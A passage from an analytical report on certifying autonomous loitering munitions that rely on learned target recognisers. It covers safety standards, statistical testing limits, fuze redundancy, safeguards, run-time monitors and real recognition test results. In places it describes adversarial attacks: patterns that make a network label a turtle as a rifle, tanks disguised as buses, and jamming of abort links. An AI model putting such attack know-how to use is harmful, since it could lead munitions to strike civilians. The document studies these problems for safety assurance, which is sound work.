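For the most critical ordinary software, engineers also use a strict test measure called modified condition/decision coverage. For example, a munition might arm only if it is airborne, is more than 500 metres from the launcher and has received an authorisation code. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which would expose a condition the programmer had left out by mistake. A neural network contains few decisions of this kind, because it does nearly the same arithmetic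 on every image. Engineers could run all of its code with a handful of images and still not learn which vehicles it misidentifies.

Engineers cannot instead test the software on every possible image. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has more than 10<sup>24,000</sup> possible versions. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, conclude that engineers probably could not complete the full index 1 work on a learned function. The Department of Defense was less pessimistic in its precepts guide that year, judging existing methods sufficient for the time being but likely to become insufficient for autonomous functions. It said reviewers might then be unable to certify the software.

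Computer scientists can prove some narrow facts about a trained network, for example that slightly darkening a particular picture will not change its label. To prove that a network will never mistake an ambulance for a tank, they would first need to define mathematically everything that looks like an ambulance.

The recogniser's behaviour also depends on its training images, which the required tasks in MIL-STD-882E do not mention. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, list 31 possible root causes of failure in AI systems, including mislabelled images, missing examples of rare situations and data that someone has corrupted. They pair each cause with at least 15 functions of a weapon, from transport to detonation, which gives safety engineers at least 465 combinations to assess.

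Retraining is harder to check than an ordinary code change. If a programmer corrects a line in the arming code, engineers can work out which functions use that line and check them again. But retraining the recogniser to find a new model of tank can change every weight, and might make it worse at telling buses from troop carriers. The precepts guide treats earlier validation as void if a machine goes on learning afterwards. Munitions that learned separately in the field would also start to behave differently from one another, so a test of one would reveal less about the rest.

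### Giving the software less authority

Nagy and Sivapragasam propose avoiding index 1 instead of trying to meet its requirements. If designers add enough human control and independent safeguards to put a learned function in category 3, its index falls to 2 and the code analysis is no longer required. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which certifies the US Navy's weapons as safe, paid for the research because it expected to have to assess such systems.

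The researchers worked with a fictional system that clearly resembles a guided weapon. Two robots carry hazardous packages to one person, following satellite navigation most of the way and then switching to an image-recognising seeker for the final approach. People who look like the recipient are in the surrounding streets, and handing a package to the wrong person is a Catastrophic mishap.

Nagy and Miller use the same scenario to find places where a person could step in. They break the job into tasks, colour-code how well the machine and the human can each perform them, and check whether the human can observe the machine, predict its next move and redirect it. They acknowledge that the colours are subjective. Their suggested controls include an abort button, a visual check of the recipient, and a switch from the learned recogniser to a conventional method.

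They then argue that human involvement solves the evaluation problem by lowering a function's criticality, which removes the need for a code check. This conclusion is premature. In the seeker example, a confirming operator was not enough to move a potentially lethal function out of index 1. Even in category 3, the recogniser would be as opaque as before, and the programme would no longer have to inspect its code. The approach makes sense if the other safeguards catch the recogniser's mistakes, but then the weapon's safety depends on those safeguards and on how well operators supervise. It is also of little use to an army that wants a munition to work without an operator. Both papers apply their methods to the invented robots, not to a real weapon.

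### Setting limits around the software

The precepts guide contains 36 recommendations for unmanned systems: nine for programme managers, 12 for operation and 15 for design. Several apply directly to the munition. It should engage only targets that an authorised person has defined beforehand. Someone should validate newly learned behaviour before it affects the munition's safety functions, and the operator should be able to switch learning off. A programme may depart from a precept if it documents its engineering reasons and the risk acceptance authority approves.

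The guide also introduces the "deterministic checkpoint", where an operator or a separate program reviews what the autonomous software plans to do and can block it. If the checking program is simple, conventional code, engineers can verify it thoroughly even though they cannot verify the network. The checkpoint is modeled on a civilian drone standard, in which a safety monitor watches a complex function and hands control to a simpler, trusted one if the drone exceeds its limits.

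On the loitering munition, a checkpoint could block any dive outside the agreed area or after the agreed time. It would not detect that a vehicle inside the area was a bus. The munition needs a learned recogniser for that because a simple program cannot do it reliably.

Weapons used such limits long before the guide appeared. The Phalanx gun checks an object's speed and course against fixed criteria before firing, which works well enough for missiles because little else flies at a ship that fast. There seems to be no public account assessing any weapon with a learned recogniser against the 2021 precepts.

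### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find ways accidents can happen even when no component fails. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information returns to each controller. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

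In the munition, one such command is the operator's confirmation. Suppose the video reaches the operator three seconds late. The operator sees a tank in the seeker's box and confirms it, but by then the tank has driven behind a building and the seeker has moved its box to a bus. The munition dives on the bus, even though the camera and radio worked correctly and the operator correctly identified the tank. The analysts might respond with a rule that a confirmation applies only to the exact image the operator saw, and lapses if the seeker changes target.

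STPA is useful for learned software because analysts can ask what would happen if the network produced a wrong label without knowing why it did so. It is harder to use with risk thresholds because it produces scenarios and design rules but no probabilities.

In one of the better tests of STPA, published in 2016, a team that included Leveson used it to analyze the warning system on the UH-60MU, an experimental fly-by-wire version of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. The team compared the results with a separate analysis that used traditional methods. With STPA, they found the same causes of hazards and others that the traditional analysis had missed, including design flaws and problems with how the crew and components interacted. The comparison is less persuasive because Leveson invented STPA.

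In the mid-2000s, analysts also applied an early form of STPA to an actual weapon, the American ballistic missile defence system, to look for ways an interceptor might launch by accident. By Leveson's account, they found so many that the government delayed deployment by six months to fix them. The study did not assess a trained recogniser that picks targets.

### Safety cases for machine learning

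A safety case can include evidence that the level-of-rigor tasks leave out. Researchers at the University of York published a method for building one in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, and each one supplies part of the argument and the evidence for it:

1. **Scope.** The engineers describe what the learned component does in the wider system and where people will use it.
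2. **Requirements.** They turn the system's safety needs into measurable demands on the component, such as how often it may label a bus as an armoured vehicle at a given range.
3. **Data.** They justify their choice of training and test images, and show that these cover the expected conditions.
4. **Learning.** They record how they chose and trained the model.
5. **Verification.** They test the model on images that its developers did not use.
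6. **Deployment.** They show that the component still works inside the real system, and that the system can cope when it makes a mistake.

For the munition, this would mean reviewing the training images. An assessor could ask, for instance, how many showed buses in snow, and reject the safety case if none did. After retraining, the engineers would have to revisit the data, learning and verification stages instead of treating the new weights as a small update.

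The second stage is the hardest for a weapon because somebody has to decide how often the software may label the wrong target, and existing weapons standards do not set a limit. A safety case can also look convincing while resting on weak evidence, so much depends on how rigorously the assessor questions it.

The best-known published uses of AMLAS are civilian, and include an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and a satellite system that detects wildfires. British defence routinely uses safety cases, so the method would fit there with little change, but no public example appears to cover a weapon in service.

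### The joint weapon safety review

Review boards in each US service examine the work of a weapon's engineers. If two or more services will use the weapon, the boards review it together under the Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014). The Army and the Navy have one board each in this process. The Air Force has two, one for non-nuclear munitions and one for directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Specialist panels on fuzes and software advise the boards.

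The boards must review the weapon before it enters service. The programme sends them a package of safety data at least 45 days before the review, and they respond with one set of findings. Acquisition officials, not the boards, decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

After a software update, the boards examine only the changed component and any others whose safety the change affects, though they also consider the effect on the whole system. This avoids a lot of unnecessary work with ordinary software. Retraining a recogniser, however, may change only a single file but could alter how the munition responds to anything its sensors detect.

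A board can also lack the means to judge learned software. Nagy and Sivapragasam listed the people with a stake in the Navy's AI safety work. In their list, the board member knows that the AI matters for safety but has no set of tools for checking it, the sailor or soldier who will use the weapon assumes that it is safe, and the programme manager accepts the risk under pressure to meet a military requirement.

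Hall (2017), an analyst on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, was more optimistic. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, he argued that existing review practice would suit autonomous weapons with minor changes. He pointed out that safety work starts while officials are still deciding what kind of weapon to buy, and that a weapon needs a safety endorsement on its way to full development.

Hall also wanted autonomous weapons to meet three measurable requirements: protecting friendly people from attack, surviving attack themselves, and exchanging data with other military systems. A weapon that misses the safety threshold for such a requirement can lose its official approval. Surprisingly for a safety proposal, none of the three measures how often a weapon strikes the wrong target.

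The Pentagon has since abolished the requirements process Hall relied on. Bertuca (2026), in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*, reported that the replacement gives the individual services more authority. The joint safety review has its own Pentagon instruction, separate from the old process.

### The revision of MIL-STD-882E

The Pentagon set up a working group in September 2021 to decide whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, cancel it or replace it with a civilian standard. Federal policy favours civilian standards where they are practical. According to Hales, the group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation, the industry standard GEIA-STD-0010. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because the standard had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require officials to accept a risk before exposing people to it.

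The council that oversees defence standards was not satisfied. In March 2023 it told the group to ask standards bodies whether they could write something suitable, and to identify the gaps in MIL-STD-882E. One gap was the lack of any guidance on AI or machine learning, which Green noted at a defence industry conference that year.

The group expected the gap analysis to take two or three months from June 2023. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega reported that the group had found 62 gaps and was still meeting to discuss them. It had not yet sent its questions to the standards bodies. If the council approved a revision, the Air Force would publish the changes in stages, first as MIL-STD-882F and then as MIL-STD-882G.

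In the meantime, DeLuca and Vega have also presented two Pentagon courses on AI in system safety engineering, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) provides guidance for people who test such systems during development. Neither the courses nor the guidebook replaces the software tables in the standard.

The new edition of MIL-STD-882 does not seem to have been published. A Department of the Air Force (2026) safety supplement for one of its test centres, issued in May, still cites the 2023 amendment of MIL-STD-882E. That amendment dealt mainly with civilian harm, so engineers assessing a trained seeker were apparently still using a software method from 2012.

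## Can testing prove that an autonomous weapon meets a one-in-a-million limit?

The software method in MIL-STD-882E does not produce a failure rate, so the obvious way for an army to get one is to test the weapon and count its mistakes. One in a million is a natural figure to test against because it is the limit for a fuze's safety system before arming starts, and the probability below which the risk matrix rates a potentially fatal mishap as Medium. The fuze limit concerns accidents, and none of the existing numerical limits covers strikes on the wrong target. Suppose, though, that an army allows its loitering munition to strike a wrong target in no more than one engagement in a million.

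### The number of trials

If the munition picks a wrong target with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, it has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of completing *n* trials without a mistake. A clean run is weak evidence if a bad munition could easily have had one by luck. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of that, so they find the *p* for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equals 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>, which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3. After *n* trials with no failures, they can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

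| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

An army that flew 100 test engagements a day would need 82 years to complete three million. Even then, a munition that only just met the limit, with a true rate of exactly one in a million, would have only a 5% chance of getting through the trials without a mistake. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to pick a wrong target less than once in 58 million engagements.

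The columns for one and two failures apply only if the testers planned the longer trial in advance and did not change the software. If programmers correct the fault, the testers have a different program and must start again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make the program. Only another long run without failures would show that the repair had worked.

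They also give a rule of thumb for failure-free testing. If all we know about a program is that it has run for some period without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will fail within another period of the same length. After 10,000 engagements without a mistake, there would be a 50% chance of a mistake in the next 10,000.

Finding and fixing faults one at a time becomes slower as the program improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system in which testers raised the average time between failures from 289 units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. That was a less than fourfold improvement, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

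In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about aircraft. They considered a control system that may fail in only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Engineers running 10,000 copies side by side would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock made a similar argument about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. They calculated that developers would have to drive the cars hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing test fleets could take tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

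IEC 61508, the civil standard behind Safety Integrity Levels, still highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest level. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, another part of the standard recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. A recogniser may not qualify, because suitable test images are hard to obtain. A computer could run three million stored images through it in three and a half days, at ten images a second. But three million frames from a few hundred flights provide far fewer than three million independent trials, because successive frames show the same vehicle in the same light. Every image also needs a correct label. If labellers make one mistake in 1,000, the test set will contain about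 3,000 wrong labels, while a recogniser that just met the limit would make about three errors.

### Starting with other evidence

Engineers usually know something about a product before they test it, and that knowledge can reduce the number of trials they need. Littlewood and Strigini show that this helps only if the earlier evidence is very strong. In their example, engineers want to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. For so short a test to be enough, they must essentially believe the million-hour figure before they start.

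Researchers have since developed a more cautious version of this reasoning, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a modest belief that the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the software meets its engineering target. The method then uses whichever detailed set of beliefs fits that statement and gives the least favourable result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to self-driving cars. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) estimates that good prior evidence could reduce the number of trials about tenfold. For the munition, that would still leave 300,000 trials, or about eight years at 100 a day.

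Most of the prior evidence for ordinary software comes from the analysis that its level of rigor requires. Zhao and colleagues observe that most established assurance methods cannot be used with machine learning, which makes operational testing more important. A trained recogniser therefore has the least prior evidence to supplement its testing, even though it needs that evidence most.

The most recent refinements make the task look harder. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied classifiers that can fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or missing a real danger. For the munition, these failures would be labelling a bus as a tank and failing to notice a tank. In one calculation, a classifier fails once after about 900 billion correct answers. To restore 95% confidence, it would need about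 ten trillion more, roughly 1,000 times as many as an analysis that combined the two kinds of failure would suggest.

Under weaker starting beliefs, no number of further successes restores that confidence. These beliefs allow for the possibility that the software can never make one of the two kinds of error. If it then makes that kind of error, the most sceptical reading is that it is substantially unreliable and its earlier successes were largely luck.

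Salako and Muhammad also dropped the assumption that trials are independent. When they allowed any doubt about independence, their worst-case confidence rose at first as flawless trials accumulated, then fell towards zero. A very long run without failures can mean that the software is excellent or that conditions stayed easy throughout. For example, a munition that makes no mistakes in 10,000 engagements over the same desert range may have met the same scene each time.

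### Trials and the battlefield

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which people will use the weapon. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it runs, and that engineers have no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

Suppose target-recognition software picks the wrong target once in 10,000 engagements in clear air and once in 100 in smoke. On a range where smoke affects 1% of the trials, testers would measure an error rate of about one in 5,000. In a battle where smoke affects half the engagements, the same software would pick the wrong target about once in 200, or 25 times as often as the testers had reported. They could test separately in smoke, but the same problem would arise with snow, burnt-out vehicles, refugees' carts and anything else that is more common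 in battle than on the range.

Random trials are an even poorer guide when an enemy is looking for failures. Researchers can often make a trained network mislabel an image by changing it in ways a person would barely notice, and Bloomfield and Rushby treat such adversarial examples as one of the obstacles to assuring AI. If a misleading pattern appeared by chance in only one scene in a billion, three million trials would almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who found it could paint it on every lorry. An enemy could also disguise tanks as civilian buses, and retraining the weapon's recogniser to catch those tanks would put real buses in more danger.

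Testing also has to start again each time the software is retrained. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testers to use the same version of the software for which they claim reliability. An army that retrained its recogniser every month to keep up with the enemy would have to run about 100,000 independent trials a day to complete three million before the next version. Salako and Muhammad describe ways to carry some evidence over to a new version, but these require grounds to believe that it is at least as good as the old one, and such grounds are hard to find after retraining.

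### How fuzes meet the limit

*MIL-STD-1316E* requires designers to calculate the failure rate of a fuze's safety system and then to verify it by test and analysis "to the extent practical". They do not fire three million fuzes to check the one-in-a-million limit. The calculation is credible because of how they build the fuze.

According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a briefing on fuze design, most fuzes of the First World War and earlier relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. By the Second World War, designers had begun to require two independent physical conditions for arming, such as the shock of firing and the rapid spin of an artillery shell. Each condition releases a separate lock, and either lock is enough to keep the fuze from arming. A fall from a lorry may jolt a shell hard enough to release the shock-sensitive lock, but it will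 not spin the shell thousands of times a minute.

Suppose each lock fails once in 1,000 fuzes. If the failures are independent, both locks fail in one fuze in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Engineers can check each one-in-1,000 rate with about 3,000 failure-free tests, so 6,000 tests replace three million. They would be 95% sure of each rate but only about 90% sure of both, so they would need somewhat more tests of each lock to be 95% sure of both.

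Individual tests are also easier with mechanical parts. Engineers can put a lock on a spin rig or drop it from a tower without any explosive. If it survives worse shocks than it will meet in service, they have good reason to expect it to survive milder ones. Littlewood and Strigini caution that this reasoning usually fails for software, which has no simple equivalent of stress. A recogniser that works in thick fog may still fail in light fog with the sun behind it.

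If two locks each fail in one in 1,000 fuzes, and they fail independently, both will fail in one in a million. Common causes, such as damp that corrodes both locks or the wrong grease throughout the fuze, can make this much more likely. Suppose they account for 10% of each lock's failures. Both locks then fail together from a common cause in one in 10,000 fuzes. Independent failures of both locks add less than one in a million (0.0009 × 0.0009), so the total is about 100 times the rate for fully independent locks.

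Even if better locks each failed only once in 10,000 fuzes, the design would still miss the limit unless common causes accounted for less than 1% of those failures. A third lock would add almost nothing if the same damp could corrode it. Fuze reviewers therefore pay close attention to whether the locks respond to different physical conditions. They can also take a fuze apart and look for a shared weakness, although according to the 2024 briefing, failure mechanisms become less obvious as designs grow more complex.

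### Putting barriers around a recogniser

Designers could try to copy the fuze by surrounding an unreliable recogniser with other safeguards. Suppose the recogniser selects a wrong object, such as a bus, in one engagement out of 100. To reduce wrong strikes to one in a million engagements, the other safeguards together must stop all but one in 10,000 of these errors. Four safeguards could do this if each stopped nine in ten of the errors that reached it, since 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 is one in a million.

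| Barrier | What it takes to stop nine errors in ten | What it does not prevent | When it fails together with the recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic limit | Nine in ten errors would otherwise fall outside the boundary | A strike on a bus inside the area | False satellite signals lead the munition over unfamiliar ground |
| Time limit | Nine in ten errors would otherwise come after the cut-off | A mistake in the first minutes | The attack itself sends civilian traffic onto the road |
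| Simple radar check of size and shape | The radar rejects nine in ten objects that fooled the recogniser | A strike on a civilian vehicle the size of a tank | The object resembles a real target to both sensors |
| Operator who can refuse or abort | The operator spots nine in ten errors in the seconds available | A switch to another vehicle just before impact | Smoke hides the same details from the camera and the operator |

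The geographic and time limits are the easiest to build reliably, but even a perfectly enforced boundary prevents few of the recogniser's mistakes if the army would have sent the munition only to the agreed area anyway. A shorter flight reduces the number of buses the munition meets per mission, but also the number of tanks, so the share of engagements that go wrong could stay at one in 100 even as the number of wrong strikes falls.

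The time limit does help with a hazard that the recogniser cannot address, which is that the target may change before the weapon strikes. In the ICRC's example, a bus stops carrying soldiers before it is hit. The software still identifies the right kind of bus, a radar check would confirm this, and an operator looking at the image might too. A short time limit makes it less likely that the soldiers will have left before the strike.

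An operator's contribution depends on how carefully they consider each decision. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation to the United Nations talks, which argued that someone "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgement. If an operator had to approve every target, the munition would also no longer be an autonomous weapon system. It would remain autonomous if the operator could only abort strikes, but the operator would then have to notice a mistake in time to stop it.

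The one-in-a-million result also depends on each barrier working as well on the recogniser's hardest cases as on its easiest. The radar might reject nine in ten wrong objects overall because most are shadows or small cars, yet accept nearly every bus. If one in ten of the recogniser's errors involved a vehicle so much like a target, in such poor visibility, that it got past all four barriers, the munition would strike a wrong target about once in 1,000 engagements, 1,000 times the limit. Even if only one error in 100 were of this kind, the rate would be one in 10,000.

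Experiments with ordinary software suggest that such overlaps are common. In the best-known one, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the experimenters ran them on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

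Using different designs still helps. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that combining diverse versions of a program gives some increase in reliability over a single version. A radar and a camera probably differ more than two programs written to the same specification. But the designers need to know how often both sensors will be wrong about the same object, and they cannot work this out by multiplying the sensors' separate error rates.

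Testers could try to measure how often the barriers miss the same errors. To show that a barrier misses fewer than one error in ten, they need to test it on 29 errors and see it stop them all. The recogniser makes that many errors in about 2,900 engagements. If the barriers fail independently, the same 29 errors can test all four. Otherwise, the testers must check the second barrier on errors that got past the first, the third on errors that got past the first two, and so on. For the fourth barrier, they need 29 errors that got past the other three, which would take about 2.9 million engagements. That is about as many as they would need to test the whole weapon directly, because the saving depended on assuming independence.

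Butler and Finelli make the same point more generally. Unless engineers assume that components fail independently, they must measure how often components fail together, and that rate has to be as low as the limit for the whole system. A moderately long test with no coincident failures can easily mislead them. In one of the paper's examples, each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no coincident failures. If engineers concluded that the programs failed independently, they would estimate that the combined system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

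A common cause can also affect many weapons at once. Koopman and Widen describe an incident in which an overloaded phone network stranded many robotaxis. The overload apparently came from a concert on another street. If a group of munitions relied on one radio link for their operators' abort commands, a single jammer could block those commands for all of them.

### Simulation

Engineers can simulate millions of engagements without launching anything. They can also use importance sampling to study rare dangers, showing the software difficult scenes far more often than it would normally encounter them and then adjusting the result for their actual rarity.

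For example, suppose the munition meets a bus in fog in one engagement out of 10,000. Engineers simulate several thousand of these scenes and find that the recogniser mistakes the bus for a target once in 200. Buses in fog therefore contribute 1/200 × 1/10,000, or one wrong target in two million engagements, which is half of the one-in-a-million limit. Because the engineers simulate these scenes directly instead of waiting for them to occur by chance, they need thousands of runs rather than millions.

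The adjustment depends on an accurate estimate of how common the scene is. If the next battle is in a foggy valley with a busy bus route, and the scene occurs in one engagement out of 100, its contribution to the total rises to one in 20,000. The total leaves out scenes that nobody thought to simulate, however often they occur in war. Salako and Muhammad point out that these accelerated methods typically need validated simulation models or other detailed inputs. The simulator must also reproduce the small details that the network responds to, such as how fog blurs the edge of a vehicle, and engineers can check this only against real images.

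Simulation provides stronger evidence when it finds a fault than when it finds none. If the recogniser mistakes a simulated ambulance for a tank, engineers can photograph a real ambulance under similar conditions and see whether the mistake recurs. They can decide that the software needs work without knowing how common the scene is. A million simulated engagements without a mistake are weaker evidence because the simulator may omit the conditions that would cause one.

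### Run-time monitoring

A run-time monitor checks the software while the weapon operates. In the design that Salako and Muhammad use for self-driving cars, one channel proposes an action and a separate checker examines it. A selector then allows the action or switches to a fallback that should carry little risk. On the munition, the recogniser would propose a target. The checker might test whether the label has stayed the same over the last 50 frames and whether the image resembles the training images. If either test failed, the munition would climb away instead of diving.

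Such a monitor could detect when the recogniser's label switches back and forth between "bus" and "tank". It is less useful when the recogniser is consistently and confidently wrong, as might happen when a bus resembles the armoured vehicles in its training images. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images may also be a trained network, so engineers have to find out how often it errs on the same scenes. They must also set its sensitivity, because if the monitor rejects every doubtful target, the weapon may seldom attack.

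Monitors can record evidence after the weapon enters service. Salako and Muhammad describe a staged approach for cars, in which developers start with limited use and expand it as safe operation makes them more confident. An army could do something similar, but it would accumulate evidence slowly. After 300 engagements without a mistake, it could claim only that the failure rate was below 1%, and only for that version of the software in those conditions.

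An army testing the weapon would also have to find out what each munition had hit. The dive destroys the camera, and the wreck may be behind enemy lines. When the monitor stops a strike, the vehicle drives away, and investigators must work out from the recording whether it was a legitimate target. Salako and Muhammad face a similar difficulty with cars, because the absence of a crash after a car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Their calculations assume that assessors know the right answer in each case, but an army often would not.

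### The dependability argument

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the principle that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any component on which safety depends. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they want designers to trust the learned parts as little as possible and guard them with simpler components that engineers can verify. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with efforts to make the AI itself trustworthy. Their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), objects to the shift in attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

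This is good advice for several of the munition's hazards. A simple guard can enforce limits on area and time, as the Pentagon's deterministic checkpoints can, and Bloomfield and Rushby give a geographic boundary as an example of a guard that designers can assure. The guard still needs accurate position data, so the designers must protect it against false satellite signals.

Bloomfield and Rushby's argument helps less with mistaken identity, because a guard that can recognise a bus usually needs machine learning too. They acknowledge this problem for guards that must perceive their surroundings. They suggest placing less trust in any one learned component, for instance by using different kinds of sensor and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined sets. But they reject the idea that engineers can multiply the failure rates of diverse channels to get a rate for the whole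 system, calling it "simplistic".

A more promising way to apply their argument is to use the munition only where it is unlikely to meet civilians. Suppose a civilian vehicle is in the search area during one mission in 10,000, and the munition's recogniser would cause it to attack such a vehicle one time in 100. The munition would then attack a civilian vehicle in about one mission in a million, without any improvement to the recogniser. The geographic limit can provide most of the safety here because the army has chosen an area with few civilians.

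The army would still need evidence that the area was that empty. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a figure of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent observations without a civilian vehicle, and they would have to reflect wartime traffic. Such evidence may be easier to gather for open ocean than for a road between two towns.

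## What do tests and combat use show about errors?

The number of civilians in a search area also affects how often a recogniser's identifications are wrong. A manufacturer could fairly call a recogniser 99% accurate if it found 99% of targets and wrongly marked 1% of everything else. If it scans 1,000 objects along a busy road and 10 of them are targets, it will mark about 10 targets and about 10 of the 990 other objects, so about half of the objects it marks will not be targets.

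The base rate is the share of targets among all the objects. The table shows how the same recogniser's results change as the base rate falls.

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Targets marked | Other objects marked | Share of marked objects that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.99 | 91% |

If 10 of 1,000 objects are targets, developers would have to cut the software's rate of wrong marks from one object in 100 to about one in 10,000 for 99% of the marked objects to be targets. An army could get the same result with the existing software by using it only against a tank column in open desert, where half of the objects might be targets.

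Test reports often give the share of targets a weapon finds and the share of other objects it wrongly marks as targets. A limit of one wrong target in a million engagements applies instead to the share of all engagements that are against wrong targets. To calculate that share from the two test figures, engineers also need to know how many other objects the weapon will meet for each target.

That number depends partly on how long the weapon searches. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has picked. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Even with identical seekers, the Harpy would be more likely to attack the wrong radar, because it has more opportunities to find one.

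Errors also accumulate when several steps have to go right. A munition might have to identify a tank, track it during the dive, and hit it. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three work in about 86% of attempts (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The other 14% can include both munitions that lose track of the tank and crash in a field and munitions that switch to a passing bus and hit it, so a success rate alone doesn't show how often a munition strikes a wrong target.

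### Tests of target recognition

The best-known public test images come from MSTAR, a Pentagon programme that collected radar images of military vehicles in the 1990s. In 2016 Sizhe Chen and colleagues reported that their neural network could distinguish ten types of vehicle, including tanks and bulldozers, with about 99% accuracy. The test included no other vehicles, such as buses, so it did not measure how often the network would label one as a tank.

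The test was also easier than identifying vehicles on a battlefield. The radar viewed the vehicles from nearly the same angle in the training and test images. Each type of vehicle stood on its own patch of ground, and other researchers later found that networks could often identify the type from the ground around it.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force experiment in which a change of viewing angle made a recogniser unreliable. Developers had trained it on images of a single missile seen at a slant, then tested it on images of several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence scores suggested 90%. If the scores had also been low, the errors would have mattered less, because an operator could have looked more closely.

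Weather can matter as much as angle. In 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps gave Bloomberg figures for the recognition software in Maven, the system that marks possible targets for staff. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. The software did so about 60% of the time, and below 30% in snow. These figures don't measure how often the software mistook civilian vehicles for tanks.

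Image recognition has improved since those tests, but the best models will not necessarily run on a cheap munition. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025) describes Ukrainian firms training small models on small datasets so that the models will run on inexpensive chips. One firm sells a complete guidance module, with camera and computer, for $50 to $100.

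People can fool a recogniser in crude ways. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training a robot to detect people while Marines walked around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. A human sentry would presumably have detected the two under the box. These errors were all missed targets, which make a weapon less effective but do not in themselves harm civilians.

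Patterns designed to fool recognition software can also make it detect a target that is not there. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with such a pattern on its shell, and a standard image-recognition network labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different angles. The researchers had full access to the network, which an enemy might get only by capturing a munition and extracting its software. The network was not a military one, but the test measured the kind of error that matters most for civilians, labelling a harmless object as a weapon.

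### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The most widely quoted combat figures concern small Ukrainian attack drones, which operators fly using video from an onboard camera. Bondar reports that autonomous guidance raises their success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The main reason is that Russian jamming often cuts the radio link during the last few hundred metres. A guided drone can lock on to its target from outside the jammed area and finish the attack without the link.

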